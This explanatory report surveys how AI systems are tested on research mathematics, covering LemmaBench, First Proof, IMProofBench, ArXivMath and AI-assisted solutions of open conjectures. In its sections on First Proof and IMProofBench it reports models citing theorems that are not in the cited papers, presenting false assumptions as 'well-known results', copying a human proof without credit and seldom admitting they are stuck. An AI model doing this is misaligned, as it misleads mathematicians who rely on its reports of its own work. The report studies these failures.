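| GPT-5.5 | 40.8 | 65.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.3 | 51.8 | 40.9 |

GPT-5.5's score varies by 25 points depending on the judge, while the three provers' scores differ by at most 18 points under any single judge. Gemini is the only judge that ranks Gemini first.

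Human experts have checked only the first round. They read 44 proofs and confirmed as correct between 67% and 83% of those a model had accepted, depending on the model. These rates are rough because there were only 10 to 20 proofs per model. *LemmaBench* doesn't report how often a judge rejected correct proofs. The researchers expect later judges to be at least as reliable, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on the April proofs, so at least one of them made mistakes.

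Other evidence suggests that model judges are more often too generous. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Seven models then marked the same proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of them, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average mark by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. These judges are now old, and the problems are coursework, but unfamiliar research is probably harder for a model to mark.

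One remedy is to show the judge a correct proof. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how fast. Its judge agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 marked proofs, but the team also used expert-marked proofs to tune the judge's instructions, so that figure may be too high. The team also found that a model judges its own proofs poorly but another model's competently, which is a problem for LemmaBench's headline scores.

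### How much the setter gives away

GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% of the TCS-Bench statements, and a Google harness proved 71%. Claude Opus 5 proved 33%, mostly because it ran out of tokens on 162 tasks. It proved about 71% of the 138 it finished.

These scores are much higher than LemmaBench's, but the tasks come from papers published between 2020 and 2026, and the models may have seen many of the proofs. The models are also often given the paper's earlier lemmas. A list of lemmas is close to a plan of the proof, and finding that plan is a large part of the research. TCS-Bench can leave out some lemmas to make a task harder.

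Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, went further and withheld all of them. They took 398 main theorems from 138 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2026. If a theorem was about "Algorithm 1", they asked the model to prove that an algorithm with the same guarantees exists, so it had to invent one. The best score for a single direct attempt was 6.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, reached 18.8% with ten rounds of feedback from a judge, and 23.6% when the researchers counted a theorem as proved if any of five such runs succeeded.

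We can't compare this directly with the 68% on TCS-Bench, because the papers, judges and model settings are different. Still, a gap this large suggests that the intermediate steps help the models a lot. Even in the harder version, people have already chosen the theorem and the relevant earlier papers. Yang and colleagues say their benchmark covers only the stage of research after those choices.

They were also more careful than most about lost assumptions. Experts wrote rules for restoring missing conditions, such as what information an algorithm may look at, and all 40 statements the team checked after finishing the rules were faithful to the papers. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is encouraging, but with a sample of ten the true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

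### Staying ahead of contamination

Taking questions from new papers seems to work well against memorisation. In *RealMath*, three older models did better on papers from after their training than on papers from 2022. Yang and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage on papers from before a model's assumed cutoff date. LemmaBench's protection is a little weaker than it looks, because it uses the latest version of each paper, and a paper revised last week may have been public for a year. The First Proof project avoids this problem by using unpublished lemmas contributed by mathematicians, with referees judging the proofs.

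Because the papers are public, a model could look up the answers, so the testers also have to block web search. The tests therefore don't measure literature search, the ability that most impressed the mathematicians who tried Grok 4.

### Scores from late 2026

ArXivMath, which Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*, provides the nearest equivalent to a current RealMath score. Every month, a model screens new papers, rejects about 95% of them based on their abstracts, and writes questions with one exact answer. A person then checks the questions. Each edition costs about $100 in computing and takes a day of someone's time. Since August, the questions have focused on open problems that new papers have settled.

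The table gives scores in per cent on two tests from October 2026. The second, BrokenArXiv, is described below.

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 58.0 |

In August, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 55 of 57 ArXivMath questions correctly (96.5%). For 25 of the 57, an earlier paper had stated that the answer was unknown, so the model correctly answered at least 23 questions that had recently been open. This is much closer to research than anything in MATH, but a mathematician would also need a proof before publishing the answer, and ArXivMath doesn't require one.

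Its questions are also guaranteed to have neat answers. BrokenArXiv removes that guarantee by asking models to prove claims that new papers have refuted. One such claim is that a certain kind of group exists in which two random elements commute (give the same product in either order) with probability exactly 1/17. A model gets full marks for saying that the claim is false, two-thirds for saying that it can't prove the claim, and nothing for a false proof, so a model that always gave up would score 66.7%.

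Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath but far worse on BrokenArXiv, where it would have scored higher by always giving up. Someone testing their own conjecture, which may well be false, would have good reason to prefer Claude, but they couldn't learn this from the ArXivMath scores.

The same team's ArXivLean avoids unreliable judges by requiring proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in September, 47.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%. To keep the test feasible, though, a person selects only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean.

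Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Dekoninck and colleagues take this, probably rightly, as a sign that automatic extraction hasn't distorted their questions much. For ranking models, then, a day spent checking generated questions gives nearly the same result as weeks of expert work. But both tests mark only final answers, and differences in the models' general capability could explain most of the correlation.

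None of these tests requires a model to find its own question. Dekoninck and colleagues tried something similar by giving four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic for their blog on AI and mathematics and write a post. The two OpenAI models wrote long technical posts, each about a single problem, that a general reader couldn't follow. Only Claude Opus chose a highly relevant topic and had something new to say about it, though its post still needed editing.

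## First Proof: unpublished lemmas judged by referees

LemmaBench takes its lemmas from public papers, and its scores depend heavily on which model marks the proofs. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids both problems but is very small. The organisers collect statements that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, and give them to AI systems ten at a time. Since the second round, specialists have refereed every proof. The three rounds so far took place in February, June and October 2026.

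### February: a week of open attempts

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Proof* that most mathematics benchmarks used contest questions, "an artificial domain that does not reflect the practice of creative mathematics". Frieder and colleagues had made a similar complaint fourteen months earlier. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore wanted questions that had come up in a mathematician's own research, that the mathematician had since solved, and whose answers had never been made public.

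Ten of the paper's eleven authors contributed one question each. Every question had a proof of about five pages or less, because the authors thought the AI systems of the time couldn't handle longer proofs. As a result, many of the questions were lemmas from larger works and not important enough to publish alone.

Eight of the ten questions have yes-or-no answers. Someone guessing at random would get about four of those right, so scoring final answers would be nearly useless, and only the proofs are worth marking.

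The team published the questions with encrypted solutions and released them unencrypted on 13 February, about a week later. Anyone could try the questions with any system and full web access. Nobody enforced rules or marked the attempts, and the team said ten questions without a marking scheme were not a benchmark.

Public models proved two of the ten lemmas correctly, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. After experts found a gap in one of its proofs, the company still believed at least five were correct.

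It is hard to say how much of this the model did alone. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI saying it ran the model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Scientific American reported that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues, with mathematicians checking the results. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could then judge "how much is human and how much is AI". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers also found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

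### June: four systems and thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and a specialist checked each proof. Each contributor also wrote in advance what was new in the argument and how hard the problem was. Each system then had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help.

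Only systems built on publicly available models could enter. This excluded Aletheia, Google's system for research mathematics, as 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, points out. Four systems took part:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem once with a short prompt asking for a complete and rigorous proof.
- ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, with other companies' models as well.
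- The UCLA Moonshot Harness, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro.
- Momus, a Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its calls.

Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days and judged the proofs as they would for a journal. They knew the systems only by animal code names. Two or three referees read each proof, and the organisers, acting as editors, combined their reports into one verdict.

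| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that a specialist could readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as passes. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to treat a revision as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without anyone checking the correction. They also told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right or nearly right. The referees agreed that one of UCLA's passing proofs was not fit to publish as written.

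ProofCouncil passed six problems, UCLA and ChatGPT five each, and Momus one. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem, since ChatGPT solved it and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. This is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven" out of ten.

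### A short, wide strip of paper

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and taping the ends together makes a Möbius band. This is easy with a long, thin strip and impossible with a short, wide one. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Mathematicians already knew that strips just above that ratio work. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it on and off for about four.

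For First Proof, he changed the band's material so that the systems couldn't simply cite his theorem. The band now consists of flat triangles, each with one edge on the border of the strip. When the strip is folded into a band in space, every triangle's border edge must get shorter and its other two edges must get longer. The task was to prove that the limit is still √3.

The main idea of Schwartz's proof is to find two straight segments that run across the strip from border to border and lie in the same plane, at right angles, without crossing, like the two strokes of a T that may not quite touch. Part of the argument then needs only school geometry.

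1. Let the strip have width 1 and length β. Each segment crosses the strip, so it is at least 1 long, and the folding lengthens it.
2. Take one segment as the base of a triangle and the far end of the other as its top. With the right choice of base, the triangle's base and height are both more than 1.
3. The shortest possible perimeter for a triangle with base 1 and height 1 is 1 + √5, or about 3.24.
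4. A Möbius band has a single border, which runs twice along the strip, so it was 2β long before the folding shortened it. It passes through all three corners of the triangle, so it must be longer than the perimeter.
5. Therefore 2β is more than 3.24, and β is more than 1.618.

Getting from 1.618 to 1.732 requires a finer comparison that accounts for how the segments slant across the strip. A complete answer must also show that every length just above √3 works.

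Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof would solve the problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it would need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT all passed by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, down to the labels on the points, without citing it. UCLA's proof cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. The organisers say that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

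For the other half of the problem, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised and impressed the referees. None of the systems drew a diagram, though mathematicians in this field would expect one.

### An answer that nobody has in full

Problem 3 is also easy to state. Suppose shareholders vote on a proposal, each voting yes with probability p, independently of the others. On average, a fraction p of the shares will vote yes. For which values of p is the chance that at least this fraction votes yes always p or more, however the shares are divided?

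With two equal shareholders and p = 0.6, one yes vote brings in only half of the shares, so both have to vote yes. The chance of that is 0.36, less than 0.6. With three equal shareholders and p = 0.4, at least two have to vote yes, and the chance is 0.352, less than 0.4. Examples like these rule out every value of p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

The statement may hold for every p up to 1/3, but nobody has proved it. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved it for p below 10<sup>−46</sup>. Their main insight was that the problem is linked to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and only partly solved.

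ProofCouncil missed the link. It proved the statement for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which was already known, and for 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on, which appears to be new. Its answer and the human answer cover different parts of the question, and neither is complete. A program that compares answers with a stored one could not have graded this problem. The referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and novel, and asked for minor revisions.

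UCLA and ChatGPT both claimed to have proved the statement for everything up to 1/3, which would have been a much stronger result than the mathematicians' own. Each proof relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers it cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noted that one of ChatGPT's was close to another open conjecture.

### How the proofs failed

Misused references were the most common serious fault. Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, asked for a result about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT deduced the result in a few lines from an equivalent theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

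Many of the proofs also treated easy steps in great detail and hurried through the hard one. ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 8 was clear until the crucial step, where it claimed that standard arguments were enough and cited important but irrelevant books and papers. In Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, a technical term that allows for negligible exceptions. This mistake invalidated the proof, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find it.

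Other proofs did not address the problem as posed. Momus tried to prove false statements in Problems 1 and 8 and made up a definition in Problem 10. UCLA proved a weaker theorem than the one in Problem 4.

The referees also admired some of the proofs. Problem 5 concerns a string that random forces shake constantly and that gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. The task is to determine whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless.

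The contributors' statements make it possible to compare the systems' results with human effort.

| Problem | Human effort or difficulty, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Möbius bands | Quick with Schwartz's earlier proof, perhaps years without it | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Probability | A nice note, not a breakthrough | 1 of 4 |
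| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of one person's working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Random processes | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattices | Four to five months, including work on a larger conjecture | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Topology | Three to four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Suitable for an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Short for someone who knows a recent trick | 3 of 4 |
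| 10. Operator algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Human effort was a poor predictor of which problems the systems solved. ChatGPT solved Problem 6 for $11, while all four systems failed on Problems 8 and 10, which the contributors thought a graduate student could do. 王 reports that Williams told Nature the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder, but that she thought they were further from the published literature. This fits the organisers' observation that systems did best on problems that resembled known results. By this account, an assistant would be most useful to a mathematician whose lemma is close to a published result.

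### October: nine out of ten

The third round raised the limit on the human proofs to twelve pages, and referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer, so a wrong proof scored worse than a blank answer. A proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5, which allowed for small errors that are easy to fix.

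The scores below are from *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, and the models are from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One call per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
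| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. In its press release, First Proof (2026) said that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil had passed six then, so this count apparently includes the problem it lost to the technical fault. The problems and the marking changed between rounds, so the rise can't be measured exactly, but the October problems had longer human proofs and there is no obvious reason to think they were easier.

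A harness can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but cost $1,888 instead of $36. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer. In June, the UCLA harness had passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for $4,799 instead of $117.

According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five of the problems, and three of its five submissions were correct. A mathematician might reasonably prefer this to an assistant that solved a few more problems but gave confident wrong proofs of the rest, because finding the flaw in a wrong proof can take days.

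Humanize ran on Kimi K3, which anyone can download. All of its proofs contained major errors, and the reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's leading model from December 2025. This suggests that downloadable models trail the leading ones by at least ten months in research mathematics, compared with the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks.

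The writing improved less than the mathematics. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition. GPT-6 Astra often fails to credit the work it relies on, which its nearly perfect score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 could not have shown.

### What ten problems can show

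A score on ten problems is very imprecise. The Wilson interval for the true success rate is 31% to 83% after six passes out of ten, and 60% to 98% after nine. So the difference between ProofCouncil's six and ChatGPT's five in June means very little on its own. The organisers also publish the proofs and the referees' reports, which are more informative than the totals.

The choice of problems also affects the scores. In the first round, the team tried roughly 20 questions on leading models to find the limits of their ability, and kept ten. In the second, contributors tested their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers could not include in the screening under their privacy rules, then solved five. This filtering removes easy lemmas, so a score of 50% probably understates the share of an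 ordinary mathematician's lemmas that the model could prove. The page limit has the opposite effect because it excludes results that need long proofs.

Expert time is the main obstacle to a larger test. If all 30 referees worked for both days of the June meeting, they spent 60 working days on 39 proofs, about a day and a half for each. That excludes the time other people spent writing and checking the human solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and the organisers can use each one only once because they publish it afterwards. By comparison, each monthly ArXivMath test takes one person one day.

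Human referees seemed fairly consistent about whether a proof should pass. The editors' summaries from June describe referees who disagreed about whether a proof was flawless or needed minor revisions, and others who hesitated between major revisions and rejection, but no split over whether a proof should pass. The model judges on LemmaBench disagreed far more.

### IMProofBench: more questions, kept private

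For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), several of whom later built ProofCouncil, collected questions from 44 mathematicians, which they keep private so that they can reuse them. The current version has 77 questions, ranging from hard oral exam questions for graduate students to 23 that their authors describe as open research questions. A second specialist reviews each question. Authors can try a draft on a strong model, but whether the model solves it doesn't affect whether the question is accepted, so the collection avoids First Proof's filter.

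Models can search the web and use mathematical software. Each question's author then marks the answers from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution, without knowing which model wrote them, and also notes the kinds of errors and whether the attempt contained anything useful. Frieder and colleagues had asked for this kind of marking in 2024.

Many questions also have follow-ups with final answers that a program can check, so the two ways of marking can be compared directly. One question asks for a closed formula that counts certain networks with three edges, and its follow-ups ask for the count in three particular cases. xAI's Grok 4 found the formula and answered all three follow-ups correctly. GPT-5 left its answer as a long sum, which is enough to calculate those cases, and answered two correctly.

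Across the 40 questions with follow-ups, the correlation between the follow-up scores and the authors' marks was 0.51, so final answers account for only about a quarter of the variation in the proof marks. The correlation between ArXivMath and FrontierMath is much higher, but it compares the average scores of whole models. The 0.51 is for individual answers, which are what matter to a mathematician who has just received one.

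GPT-5.4 did best, with complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46%. On the follow-ups, GPT-5.4 scored 75%. The authors thought that about two thirds of GPT-5.4's attempts offered insights that could help an expert, including some failed proofs.

The errors resemble those in First Proof. About 10% of the solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. More often, a model made one false assumption that greatly simplified the problem and confidently presented it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, so a mathematician who compared their answers could have wrongly trusted both. The models almost never reported that they were stuck.

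IMProofBench also reports how consistently people mark proofs. When several judges marked the same answers, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. This agreement is enough to rank models over many questions, but a single mark is quite uncertain.

Schmitt and colleagues also ran short of expert time. GPT-5.4's score of 49% covers 62 questions, but people had marked only 39 of its answers. A statistical model estimated the rest from the difficulty of each question and GPT-5.4's results elsewhere. The standard error is about 7 points, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 is really better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

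### The work done before the test begins

First Proof deliberately tests only one stage of research, proving a well-formed statement. Abouzaid and colleagues call this the last and most measurable stage, and argue that most of the important work lies in finding the right question and building the framework for answering it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about such shapes, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that gradually changes them.

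Abouzaid and colleagues write that by June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Leaving out such a test is defensible, since referees can agree on whether a proof is correct far more easily than on whether a definition will be useful in ten years.

Problem 7 shows how much of the work can be finished before a problem is posed. Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA and two colleagues had been studying strings of symbols that cancel one another out. They drew arcs joining the symbols that cancel and combined all the permitted drawings into a single shape. A drawing with no crossings gives a point of the shape, a drawing with one crossing gives a line, and a drawing with two gives a square. The problem was to decide whether this shape can always be shrunk continuously to a point.

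All four systems found a counterexample, including Momus, which solved nothing else. ProofCouncil showed that the shape in its example is a hollow sphere. Sarkar had written in advance that the definition of the shape was the new part and that its properties were fairly easy to work out afterwards. He and his colleagues had spent an hour proving a partial result and another two or three hours trying to extend it before they found a counterexample. The systems repeated those few hours of work, starting from a definition that someone else had invented.

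## Open conjectures: famous successes and a random sample

Mathematicians had already proved every First Proof lemma before any AI system saw it, whereas an open problem has no known solution, so solving one is research by any definition. The 2026 results provide outcome evidence that Frieder and colleagues lacked when they made their claim, so we can now ask whether the earlier scores predicted anything.

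### Three famous problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Using a longer distance on the same grid gives more pairs. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 other points at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8n pairs, since counting 16 for every point counts each pair twice.

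Some numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, but the gain grows extremely slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the largest possible number of pairs was n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The new arrangements eventually have more pairs than any grid, but the improvement matters only for enormous n, since n<sup>0.014</sup> is about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10<sup>100</sup>. The grid trick comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with more complicated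 number systems that have more symmetries, and used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by outside mathematicians, describes the proof as generated "in one shot", after which people improved the writing with the help of OpenAI's Codex. The mathematicians then checked the argument, simplified it and generalized it somewhat.

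A weaker model may have been enough to solve the unit distance problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on it without internet access. Each round passed its partial results and failed attempts to the next, and after 15 rounds the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's. Another harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only one First Proof problem in June. But the Colosseum team picked the unit distance problem knowing that an AI could solve it, which OpenAI had not known.

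The second problem, the Jacobian conjecture, is about rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and we can undo it by subtracting y². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be undone close to any point. The conjecture was that the rule can then be undone everywhere at once.

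In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he found with Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample is a function whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends several different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the whole function fits in one social media post, which made it easy to check. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

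The third problem, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the primes are spread out. A formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than √x. For x = 10<sup>24</sup>, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes, and the error would be at most around 10<sup>12</sup>. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker bound of roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>, which is 10<sup>21</sup> for the same x.

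On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Its checks correspond to four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The mathematicians who checked the proof used several separate proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

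The human contribution was much larger here. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

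An earlier attempt did not have that guidance. In August, according to Anthropic, an employee who isn't a mathematician told an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude began by trying 650 ideas, wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions, and ended with a new partial result about the zeros. The two attempts probably also used different versions of Claude, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Alpöge's guidance.

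### Successes without a denominator

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been settled in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were settled from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Since the ranking depends on mentions, djbinder's count is a better measure than a list of announcements. But famous problems also attract the most attempts, the biggest computing budgets and the best experts, so a mathematician using an AI subscription to work on her own conjecture shouldn't expect a one in three chance of an answer.

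Most evidence about AI and open problems comes from announcements, which usually don't include the number of problems tried. Suppose one model solves 1% of the problems it tries and another solves half. A company that runs the first model on 1,000 problems will get about ten proofs, and so will a company that runs the second on 20. If both publish only the proofs, their announcements will look the same. Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that much of the public evidence has this defect, and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing power or the amount of human help.

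OpenAI did give a total for its October release, which covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it got a publishable result on roughly 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all problems attempted. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. A complete Lean proof came with 42% of the results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

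Solving 6% of several thousand open problems would have seemed impossible two years earlier. Still, the model failed more than nine times out of ten, while someone who knew only about the 372 successes might expect it to solve most of what it tries. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A rate like this depends heavily on which problems go into the total.

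Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research. To learn more than whether AI can contribute, Epoch built a separate set of open problems, which has contained 50 problems since the end of July. Mathematicians contribute the problems and rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting within a subfield to a major breakthrough. They also estimate how many people have seriously tried each problem, from 2–4 to 50–100, and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page explains that the team doesn't pick problems for being hard for AI.

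Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It excluded one solution because an author had written that it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. The unit distance proof would count under this rule, but the more important Riemann proof might not.

### Two hundred conjectures at random

Another way to get a fair total is to draw problems at random. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, using OpenConjecture, a collection they update weekly with conjectures from new mathematics papers on arXiv.

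1. Software extracted 3,738 passages marked as conjectures from recent papers.
2. GPT-5 Mini read each one with the surrounding lines and kept those that the papers' authors were posing as open, which left 3,030. The rest were mostly background, or conjectures that the paper itself settles.
3. The team removed 769 that came from papers not classified mainly as mathematics.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, rejected another 337 as not really open, which left 1,924.
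5. The team drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that a paper with a dozen conjectures counted no more than any other.

They then ran three OpenAI models in turn. The first got the conjecture, the full paper, web search and a short prompt asking for a sustained attempt to prove or refute the conjecture. It could also answer "unresolved", and they told it in the prompt that a proof with a gap was far worse than admitting failure. Unresolved conjectures went to a stronger model along with the failed attempt, and those still unresolved went to a third. They turned off web search after the first pass because the model had spent much of its effort reviewing the literature, making a median of 40 search queries per conjecture.

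| Model | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The models produced answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of under two dollars per attempt. A new copy of the same model then reviewed each answer with access to the paper, and 84% passed. That is about 105 answers, or just over half the sample.

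No expert has checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the rate at which models solve open problems. A model and its copy can make the same mistake. In LemmaBench's first round, human experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a model had accepted. At those rates, between 70 and 87 of the 200 answers here would be correct, or 35% to 44%. This estimate is very rough because these models are newer and the problems are different.

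A correct answer may not address the question the mathematician meant to ask. One model's counterexample to a conjecture about networks was a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". Another counterexample was the trivial group, which has only one element. Similarly, the statement that every tree (a connected network without loops) has at least two ends is false for a single point, and a textbook author would correct it by adding "with at least two points". In a separate review, a model judged that a sizeable share of the counterexamples from the first two passes probably exploited imprecise wording of this kind.

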